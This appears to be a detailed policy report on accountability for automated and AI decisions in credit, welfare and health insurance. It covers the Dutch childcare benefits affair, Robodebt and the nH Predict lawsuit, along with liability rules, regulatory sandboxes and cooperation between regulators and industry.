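In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be sufficient, such as how much more regular the applicant's income would have to be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

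Other rules cover cases in which a person takes part in the decision.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A machine alone makes a significant decision | Human intervention, a chance to state their case, and a way to contest the decision |
| Revised EU Consumer Credit Directive, from 20 November 2026 | Automated processing of personal data forms part of a credit check | An explanation, a chance to state their case, and a review by a person |
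| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer uses the output of most listed high-risk systems in a decision that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK rules, since February 2026 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a way to contest it |

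The credit directive probably helps Marta most, because it doesn't require her to prove that the officer's five-minute review was a formality. Article 86 of the AI Act will matter more to benefit claimants, who have no such directive. The article gives them a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. It also depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before they start in December 2027.

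The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally lets firms and agencies make significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they provide the safeguards in the table. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data such as health records. The change makes useful automation easier, but protection depends more on people contesting decisions, which most people don't do.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

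The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked their entitlement later. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters, and a different safeguard was missing at each stage.

| Stage | What happened | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications, and foreign nationality could raise the score | A test for bias before use |
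| Review | Officers checked the highest-scoring applications without seeing why the model had picked them | Reasons that a reviewer could question |
| Suspension | Officials stopped payments during investigations, in one case to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency | Evidence about each family, and a hearing first |
| Demand | A missing signature or a small unpaid fee could cost a family the whole year's benefit | A penalty in proportion to the mistake |
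| Collection | Officials refused payment plans to parents they classed as seriously negligent | A check on that label |
| Appeal | Parents received incomplete or blacked-out files, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 | Access to the evidence, and a court that would question the rule |

Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The national ombudsman called for compensation in 2017, but the government did not resign over the affair until January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. Parents whom the state recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied, and the state had recognised more than 40,000. Parliament also changed the law so that officials can take hardship into account.

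The model explains only part of the harm. It selected cases, but officials and courts chose to demand full repayment, and many victims came to the authority's attention through fraud investigations that didn't use the model. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly but not reduced it much.

Reed and colleagues describe the Dutch tax administration's defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this because an organisation that chooses to use a system's output is responsible for the consequences. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022.

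### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI, compared the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had declared with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her yearly income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The software would treat her as having earned an undeclared A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If such earnings would have reduced her payment by A$400, it would calculate a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, when she owed nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim benefits.

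| Stage | What happened | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, but officials went ahead | A legal check that could stop the launch |
| Calculation | Software replaced most of the checks that staff used to make | A person who compared the debt with payslips |
| Notice | Some letters went to old addresses, and many people didn't understand how the debt arose | The calculation, in plain words |
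| Proof | People had to find payslips that were often years old | A duty on the agency to prove the debt |
| Appeal | From 2017 tribunal members cancelled individual debts, but the department neither appealed nor changed the method | A duty to apply a ruling to similar cases |

The last gap, probably the most expensive, was that winning an appeal cleared one person's debt but did not stop the department from sending the same letters to everyone else. The department did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

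By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government cancelled the debts, refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible civil action or prosecution. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. It has also replaced the tribunal and revived an independent council that monitors the overall system of administrative decisions, which should make it harder to ignore a run of lost appeals.

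### Insurers' refusals of care

Many US insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, mostly to manage prior authorisation requests.

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage (the private alternative to traditional Medicare). *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care they need after leaving hospital. After Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year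 of care until he died. Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

The company denies that nH Predict decides insurance claims, calling it a care-support tool and saying that qualified physicians determine what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The judge dismissed most of the legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims rest on the insurer's policies, which promised that clinical staff would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents going back to 2017, including staff pay and performance reviews, which could show whether employees were really free to disagree with the tool.

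The families also want compensation for premiums, arguing in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for a review service they didn't get. The case won't be ready for trial until about December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That is four years after the families sued. A lawsuit may reveal how a tool works, but it is too slow to help a patient who needs care this week.

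People with insurance through an employer have even fewer options. ERISA, a federal benefits law, generally lets them recover the refused benefit but not damages for harm caused by the delay. Monahan notes that it also overrides much state law.

### Why a high reversal rate proves little

The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from this allegation and covers only appealed denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives firmer figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Insurers fully or partly denied 7.7% of prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed.

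| Per 10,000 denials | UnitedHealth complaint | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,150 |
| Overturned | 18 | 928 |
| Upheld on appeal | 2 | 222 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,850 |
| Share of all denials that could be wrong | 0.18% to 99.98% | 9.3% to 97.8% |

The lowest figure in each range applies if every unappealed denial was correct, and the highest applies if all of them were wrong. The reversal rate can't narrow the range, because appealed denials aren't a random sample of all denials. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, the treatment is expensive or the hospital employs someone to do it. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost roughly half as much as the revenue at stake. Some denials are reversed because a missing document arrived later, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence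 the insurer had.

A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong. Federal auditors randomly sampled denials made by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in 2019. *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* reports that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below the reversal rate, but the same share of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would be more than 500,000 wrong denials. An insurer could do the same check cheaply. If independent doctors rechecked 300 random denials and found 13% of them wrong, the true rate would probably be between 9% and 17%.

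Insurers have had to publish their prior authorisation figures since March 2026, and InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* advises people to consider them when choosing a plan. The denial rate is informative, though it depends partly on which services need approval. The reversal rate can mislead, because making appeals harder may raise or lower it even if the insurer's initial decisions stay the same.

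### Requiring a clinician's decision

Several states have responded by requiring a person to make the decision. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* lists laws from Illinois and California in 2024 and from Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas in 2025, and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counts seven more. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before an insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington has since June 2026 allowed only licensed health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary and required insurers to report on denials made with the help of AI.

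These laws stop a program from refusing care by itself, but they don't guarantee a real review. In a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx, patients allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches, at about one a second. If so, a doctor still made every decision. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* points out that software can also steer clinicians by selecting requests for extra scrutiny and flagging documents as incomplete. Washington's reporting duty may therefore achieve more than its rule about who signs.

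Traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation, began testing it in six states on 1 January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR, covers services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as some injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

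The appeal rule is weaker than it looks, because an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). Someone therefore has to risk not being paid. If a company wrongly refuses 100 requests, and doctors go ahead with five of them and win their appeals, the company still keeps its share for the other 95. Low quality scores can reduce the company's pay, but those scores also depend partly on appeals.

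Some evidence suggests that the clinicians' review matters. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had initially failed. These figures cover a short period in one state, and some requests may have succeeded because the requesting doctor added a document.

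The pilot had early problems explaining decisions to people. In February the government told one company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. It told a second company that the company had sent no letters, and a third that some of its letters were blank or incomplete. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, interprets the released records as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious, because the government's letters don't show how individual patients fared. Two companies blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

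*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, from the University of Minnesota, summarises a *JAMA* study that compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. The drop in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the decline isn't yet evidence for or against the pilot. The pilot's funding depends on a spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

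### Who answers for harm

A patient or borrower who proves that a decision was wrong still needs someone to hold responsible. The responsible party may be a manager, a professional, the deployer or the provider, and each is liable for different things.

British financial regulators can hold individuals to account. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must assign each important area to a named senior manager. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can fine the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, a regulator fined the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready for a change of computer systems. The change had locked customers out of their accounts. A bank that buys an AI agent depends on its supplier in the same way, though the TSB case involved no AI.

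What counts as a reasonable step is less clear when the manager can't predict what an agent will do. Reed and colleagues think the Financial Conduct Authority is unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. But the Mills Review, which the authority published in 2026, left the question to future reform of liability law.

Courts generally judge a doctor by what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who follows wrong advice from software can be negligent, and so can one who ignores correct advice. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Doctors who expect such verdicts have a reason to follow the software against their own judgement, which defeats the purpose of having them review its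 advice. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and can also be liable for their own failures, such as ignoring months of warnings about a tool.

The EU has made it easier to claim compensation from the provider. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help the family of the patient who died after the hypothetical triage update, since nobody could establish for certain which of the missed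 patients the update had harmed.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so Marta could not use it to claim compensation for her refused loan. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Marta could still sue under data protection law if the bank or the software firm broke it and she suffered damage as a result.

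### Blame for the nearest person

In all three sectors, the employee closest to the decision can end up with the blame. The loan officer signed Marta's refusal, but the software firm chose the training data, and the bank chose the passing score and allowed five minutes per file. Disciplining the officer would leave those choices in place for the next applicant.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The regulated firm would remain primarily responsible, but regulators could also act against developers and the companies that adapt their models. This would put pressure on the people who can correct the fault. But a bank, a software firm and a model developer could each blame the other two while the affected person waits.

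Courts and legislators could avoid this by deciding separately who compensates the person and who bears the cost in the end. The bank or hospital would pay first, because it is the only party the person has dealt with, and would then recover the money from its supplier if the supplier was at fault. Employers already pay for their employees' negligence in much the same way. For harm that nobody could have foreseen, a compensation fund financed by the industry could pay without proof of fault. However, the fund would give companies less reason to prevent the harm unless those with worse records paid more into it.

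A deployer that pays compensation first needs a contract that lets it recover the money from the supplier, but a small hospital may have to accept terms that limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. The new directive stops makers from using a contract to escape liability to an injured patient, but it doesn't give the hospital the same protection for its own losses.

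## Cooperation between regulators and industry

A small hospital that can't negotiate its supplier's liability usually can't make the supplier share much information either. Regulators have more power, but they struggle to write good rules for systems they know mainly from documents. Some now test AI systems or write guidance with the firms that build or use those systems.

### What each side lacks

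Regulators rarely see how a system behaves in use. Reed and colleagues point out that developers and users each know only some of its risks, and that commercial secrecy often keeps them from sharing what they know. A financial supervisor that examines only the bank using the system therefore misses the risks known only to the developer.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), points out that examining one firm at a time can also miss a fault that many firms share. Suppose 40 lenders use the same credit model, and each normally refuses 100 self-employed applicants a month. An update adds five wrongful refusals at each lender. Each lender's monthly count already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, so no lender notices the increase. Across all 40, the expected total is 4,000 with a standard deviation of about 63, so the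 200 extra refusals stand out.

Firms often don't know how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describes projects that work in trials but never reach customers, partly for this reason. Respondents asked whether a system needs 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether it has to match a person or do much better. Some senior managers hold back because they don't know what would count as reasonable steps.

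Only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. Many of the others came from consultancies, start-ups and technology companies, some of which would gain from faster adoption. The feedback is therefore better evidence of what the AI industry wants than of what stops banks from adopting AI.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The FCA opened the best-known one in 2016. A firm had to show that its product was new, could benefit consumers, was ready to test and needed the sandbox. The firm then agreed a plan with the FCA that limited the number of customers and the length of the test, usually to about six months, and set out how it would compensate anyone it harmed.

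The FCA could give the firm a restricted licence, advise the firm on its case, waive some FCA rules or promise not to take action over the test. It couldn't waive an act of Parliament. After the test, the firm sent in a report and either sought a full licence or dropped the product. Of the 69 firms that applied to the first group, the FCA accepted 24, and 18 of those went on to test.

Later schemes copied parts of this model, but they differ in what they relax and publish.

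| Scheme | Who gets in | What the regulator relaxes | How it ends | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Firms with a new product that is ready to test | Some of its own rules, case by case | A report, then a full licence or withdrawal | Firms' names and some general lessons |
| AI Act sandboxes | Providers, with priority for small EU firms | Fines under the Act, for firms that follow the plan in good faith | An exit report that can support approval | Yearly summaries; the exit report only if both sides agree |
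| AI Airlock | Developers whose product raises a regulatory problem | Nothing | A case study, with no approval | Long reports on each phase |
| AI Live Testing | Financial firms ready to use AI with real customers | No general exemption; firms get guidance | The second group stops testing by the end of 2026 | Firms' names; an evaluation due in early 2027 |
| Utah's agreements | Firms with the skills, money and safety plan for a test | Named state rules or penalties | Expiry after 12 months, with one possible extension | The terms, and a yearly report to legislators |

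Every EU member state should have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament. Small firms will generally take part free of charge. A firm in the sandbox must still compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can stop a test that becomes too dangerous. The firm can use its exit report in the conformity assessment, and the assessors should take it into account. But the firm can veto publication, and it has most reason to do so after a bad test, when other firms could learn the most from the report.

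### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, started a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. Unlike the FCA's sandbox, it tests the rules as much as the products. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) stresses that the Airlock is not a route to market and doesn't affect patients' care. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* says that participants pay no fee but must fund their own studies and get their own data.

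The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives enough detail to follow one participant, Newton's Tree, from application to exit. The company makes FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals.

Developers had two weeks in autumn 2024 to apply, and about 40 did. Each had to offer an innovative device that could benefit patients, raised a regulatory problem and was ready for testing. Two MHRA reviewers separately assessed each application. The agency shortlisted nine applicants and chose five, including Newton's Tree. One of the other four later became insolvent and withdrew.

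Newton's Tree signed terms that weren't legally binding and got a case manager at the MHRA. The two teams met at least weekly. They agreed to find out whether live monitoring could reveal a developing risk, and who should respond when it did.

To test FAMOS, the company installed it at NHS organisations in Leeds and Glasgow to monitor chest X-ray software from two other firms. FAMOS tracked the quality of the images, the software's results and how often staff agreed with those results. The study used past X-rays, so a mistake couldn't change anyone's treatment.

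The dashboard showed results with little delay. It also showed that images from Glasgow had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds. Over time, readers in Glasgow agreed with the software more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable.

Testing ended in March 2025, and Newton's Tree received no approval. The MHRA published the case study that October, when the final analysis was unfinished.

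The MHRA's summary describes the Glasgow trend as over-reliance on AI, but the case study supports only a weaker claim. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some worked at night. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. The test therefore can't separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness, and a single reader could have caused the trend. More agreement with the software, like a low override rate, could also mean the software was usually right.

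The pilot also did not settle how much a measure must change before someone has to act, or whether the hospital or the manufacturer is the one who must act.

### What the other Airlock tests found

AutoMedica tested a language model that looks up its answers in national clinical guidelines. The model invented nothing in its answers to 436 medical questions, while a model without the guidelines invented content 23 times. This is a large improvement, but a system that invents something once in every 150 answers on average would still have about a 5% chance of inventing nothing on the same test.

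Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another model to help judge them. The MHRA warned that one model may reinforce another's errors instead of catching them. Nobody assessed the clinical accuracy of the product itself, because time ran out.

The MHRA didn't have access to the test data or review the companies' technical files, so it didn't independently confirm these results. It considered this acceptable because it wanted to find gaps in the rules, not to approve products. Hospitals shouldn't treat participation in the Airlock as evidence that a product is safe.

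The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven more participants, chosen from 51 applicants. One was Tortus, whose software writes notes of medical consultations. The tests examined when such a tool stops recording what a doctor said and starts influencing the diagnosis, for example by suggesting a diagnostic code. The results showed that systems built on language models can drift into functions outside their intended purpose unless something actively prevents it. The MHRA also warns that human review may weaken as people get used to a tool being right.

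Only 14% of the phase 2 applications concerned products already on the market, while 68% were for prototypes or products in pre-clinical development. The Airlock's "real-world" tests also use past or synthetic data, so the MHRA learns less from them about everyday use than the term suggests.

The third phase, which opened on 6 October 2026, could help with this. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, it focuses on oversight after sale and also accepts academics and others with possible solutions. Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026) reports that the government is providing £1.2 million a year until 2029. This funding should allow longer tests. Phase 2 participants had only about six months, and the Airlock's technical experts recommended six to twelve.

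### Live testing with real customers

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme comes closer to ordinary use. It is for firms that are ready to deploy AI with real users, according to techUK's *FCA opens second cohort applications for AI live testing* (2026). The second group started testing in April 2026. *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI* (Tuahene, 2026) lists eight participants, including Barclays and UBS. Their projects include payments made by AI agents, detecting money laundering and explaining credit scores, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026).

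The firms get help with testing and a clearer idea of what the regulator expects, while the FCA sees how the systems behave with live data. Before the programme began, respondents asked the FCA to keep it separate from ordinary supervision.

Separating testing from supervision makes firms more candid, but it can leave customers unprotected. Suppose a bank discovers during testing that its payment agent has sent 300 transfers to the wrong accounts. The bank will hesitate to disclose this if the testing team reports everything to the bank's supervisors. If the team reports nothing, customers may wait for their money while the bank looks for the cause. The two sides can avoid both problems by agreeing in advance which findings must go to supervisors, such as any customer loss that the bank hasn't repaid within a week.

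The FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. To be useful to other banks, the evaluation should report complaints, wrong payments and abandoned projects as well as participants' views of the programme.

### Utah's temporary exemptions

Utah passed a law in 2024 that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiate exemptions with individual companies. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to test its system, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that it will monitor the system and limit the size of the test. The resulting agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it, or adapt the rules in other ways. It lasts up to 12 months, and the company can ask for one extension of the same length.

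In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI asks patients about their condition and medicines, then renews their prescription or refers them to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but not opioid painkillers or drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can act alone in that class. Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

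Doctronic has reported that its system's treatment plan matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That result predates the pilot and comes from a different task, so it isn't evidence about the renewals. A system that agrees with a doctor can also repeat the doctor's mistake. The first 250 reviews are more relevant, but even if the doctors find no errors in them, the true error rate could be about 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000.

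Utah promised to examine safety, cost, access and whether patients get their medicines on time. It should also count the patients who never see a doctor after the software refers them to one, because a count of wrong renewals would miss them. The state can relax only its own rules, so federal laws on drugs and medical devices still apply to the pilot.

### Guidance written with banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, relies more on writing guidance with industry than on exempting firms from rules. In 2018 it worked with the industry on principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in finance. Veritas, a group of banks, insurers and technology companies, then turned the principles into tests and software and tried them on uses such as credit scoring and marketing.

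In a later project called MindForge, MAS and financial firms have worked on the risks of generative AI. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. The MindForge firms prepared a handbook on how to put such guidelines into practice. Participants contribute their methods and examples and produce documents that other firms can use, but they get no exemption. The FCA's *Regulatory fees and levies* announces an AI partnership with MAS to help firms operate in both the UK and Singapore.

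A bank can follow a worked example more easily than a principle such as "be fair". But firms that write these examples may present what they already do as good practice, and a large bank with fifty model validators may recommend checks that a small lender can't carry out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) can reduce both risks by keeping the final decision on its guidelines and asking outsiders to comment before it issues them.

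### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

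The accord could help hospitals, banks and agencies that build on these companies' models but can't inspect them. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start work without knowing exactly what to check. The accord's value to deployers will also depend on whether the companies share the audit results with them.

Critics of voluntary commitments object that a company can break them without penalty. Supporters reply that companies can start within weeks, whereas a law may take years, as the delays to the AI Act show. Public commitments also give customers and journalists something to check. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers, for example by falsely claiming to have passed an audit, but that doesn't force a company to keep its commitments. Large customers could add some pressure by writing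 the commitments into their contracts. A government that wants to rely on voluntary commitments should set a date by which it will make them compulsory if companies haven't complied.

### Supervisors that use AI

Mills wants the FCA to use AI to look for patterns across many firms. Software would compare complaints, prices and customers' outcomes in near real time, so the FCA could find a fault like the one at the 40 lenders. The software could also check documents that firms submit, draft questions to them and propose action. A human would still approve anything important. On the review's scale of autonomy, the FCA should stop short of the highest level, where AI acts by itself while people watch.

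The plan depends on firms sending more frequent data in a standard format, which large banks can do sooner than small ones. The FCA would also have to decide how big an anomaly must be before staff investigate it, or alerts could overwhelm them. If the FCA's software uses the same general-purpose model as the banks, it may miss the same errors.

Mills also recommends that the FCA expand its AI Lab, which runs Live Testing, so that it can assess models itself instead of relying on what firms and developers report. The lab wouldn't certify models, but its assessments could help a small bank that can't test a supplier's product.

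The FCA's board decides which of the Mills Review's seven recommendations to adopt. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says that the FCA will review the limits of its authority within three to six months of the July report. This matters because 26% of people in the review's research trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, although the usual routes to compensation don't cover such advice. The rules on senior managers' responsibility stay the same. The FCA has also promised to publish examples of good and poor practice by the end of 2026, and one of its officials said these must reflect firms' latest experience (FOW, 2026).

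### The National Commission's proposals for health care

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and strict limits, and the maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice.

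Provisional approval would make monitoring part of the approval process. It could also bring useful tools to patients sooner, provided the MHRA decides in advance what a model must achieve to gain full approval. Without a fixed standard, a maker with disappointing results could keep asking for more time while hospitals grow dependent on the product.

The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices, a public source of safety information about each one, and stronger enforcement. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the MHRA could fine makers that break the law. Contracts would state which risks the maker controls and which the hospital does, so that front-line staff aren't responsible for all of them. The Commission is concerned that many makers place their own software in the lowest risk class, with little outside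 scrutiny.

It also recommends greater use of sandboxes. None of this is law yet, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) page says a cross-government response will follow.

### Does cooperation make AI safer?

The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which used differences in when firms entered the FCA's sandbox to compare them with similar firms that didn't enter. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive.

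These results suggest that investors value a regulator's attention, but they don't show that customers were safer. Investors may back a lender because they expect it to earn a lot from late fees. A firm may also survive because it passes the cost of its errors on to customers. The FCA picked firms that seemed ready and useful, so these firms may have had better prospects than others even without the sandbox. Many of them also didn't use AI.

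Independent evaluations of both phases of the Airlock examined how well the programme ran. For the pilot, researchers from the University of Nottingham interviewed 25 people and observed meetings. Participants valued the access to experts and said they had learned about safety testing. In phase 2, people praised the programme, but their most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn its findings into guidance. The evaluations are good evidence that participants found the Airlock useful, but they do not show that it reduced injuries to patients.

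No study seems to have measured harm by comparing complaints, injuries or violations at participating firms with those at similar firms outside. With eleven participants in two phases, the Airlock is too small for a reliable comparison, but the MHRA could still check after two years which products reached the market and what went wrong with them.

There is a little more evidence of changes to rules. The Utah office's first research topic was AI in mental health, and in 2025 the state passed a law on mental-health chatbots that restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. In the UK, HTN reports new MHRA guidance on software that records and summarises consultations, the kind of product Tortus makes, but it is unclear how much the Airlock contributed to the guidance. The regulators could settle such doubts by publishing each sandbox finding alongside the rule it changed, or why it changed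 none.

### Capture and other objections

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because officials who hear from companies much more often than from patients may come to see problems as the companies do. In the UK, the National Commission included experts from Microsoft and Google, according to Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* reports that the government's two "AI Champions" for finance come from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, and a Lloyds business also takes part in Live Testing.

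Regulators reply that they can't understand the technology without the people who build it. The Commission's call for fines and constant monitoring also suggests that companies didn't simply get their way. But strict rules can benefit companies too. Newton's Tree, which sells monitoring, welcomed the monitoring proposal. The proposal may still be right, but such interests are why regulators should ask who would profit from each recommendation.

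The Airlock requires its expert advisers to declare their interests and puts a committee between the companies and some of the experts. These measures address open conflicts of interest better than shared habits of thought. The evaluation of phase 2 recommended more involvement of patients and the public, which could help if they have a say in which problems are tested rather than only comment on the results.

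Cooperation can favour large firms, which can spare staff for weekly meetings and pay for studies. Participants may also learn what a regulator will accept before their competitors do. Live Testing includes several of Britain's biggest banks, but micro and small businesses sent 76% of the applications to the Airlock's second phase. RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA’s 2026 rules affect AI and communications* (2026) describes another FCA scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, as aimed at smaller firms. Free entry helps only partly when the test itself is expensive. Regulators could pay for small firms' data and give everyone the same guidance on the same day.

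**Tests on patients and customers.** People in a live test may bear risks so that a company can learn. The Airlock avoids this by keeping its tests away from treatment decisions, but this means it can't measure whether a tool improves care. Limiting the number of customers reduces both the possible harm and the evidence. If a product seriously harms one customer in 1,000, a test with 500 customers has about a 61% chance of finding no such case. Regulators should therefore expand a successful test in stages instead of treating it as proof of safety. They should also require firms to tell people about the test, offer them another service and compensate them for any harm.

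Companies share more when they expect confidentiality, but a failure kept secret can happen again elsewhere. The Airlock publishes much more than most schemes, including its own limitations, although its reports aren't official guidance. Regulators could publish the purpose of each test, the number of people involved, the errors and the reason it ended, and protect trade secrets by leaving out code and customer data. They should require companies to agree to this before entering, because a company that knows it has failed is unlikely to agree.
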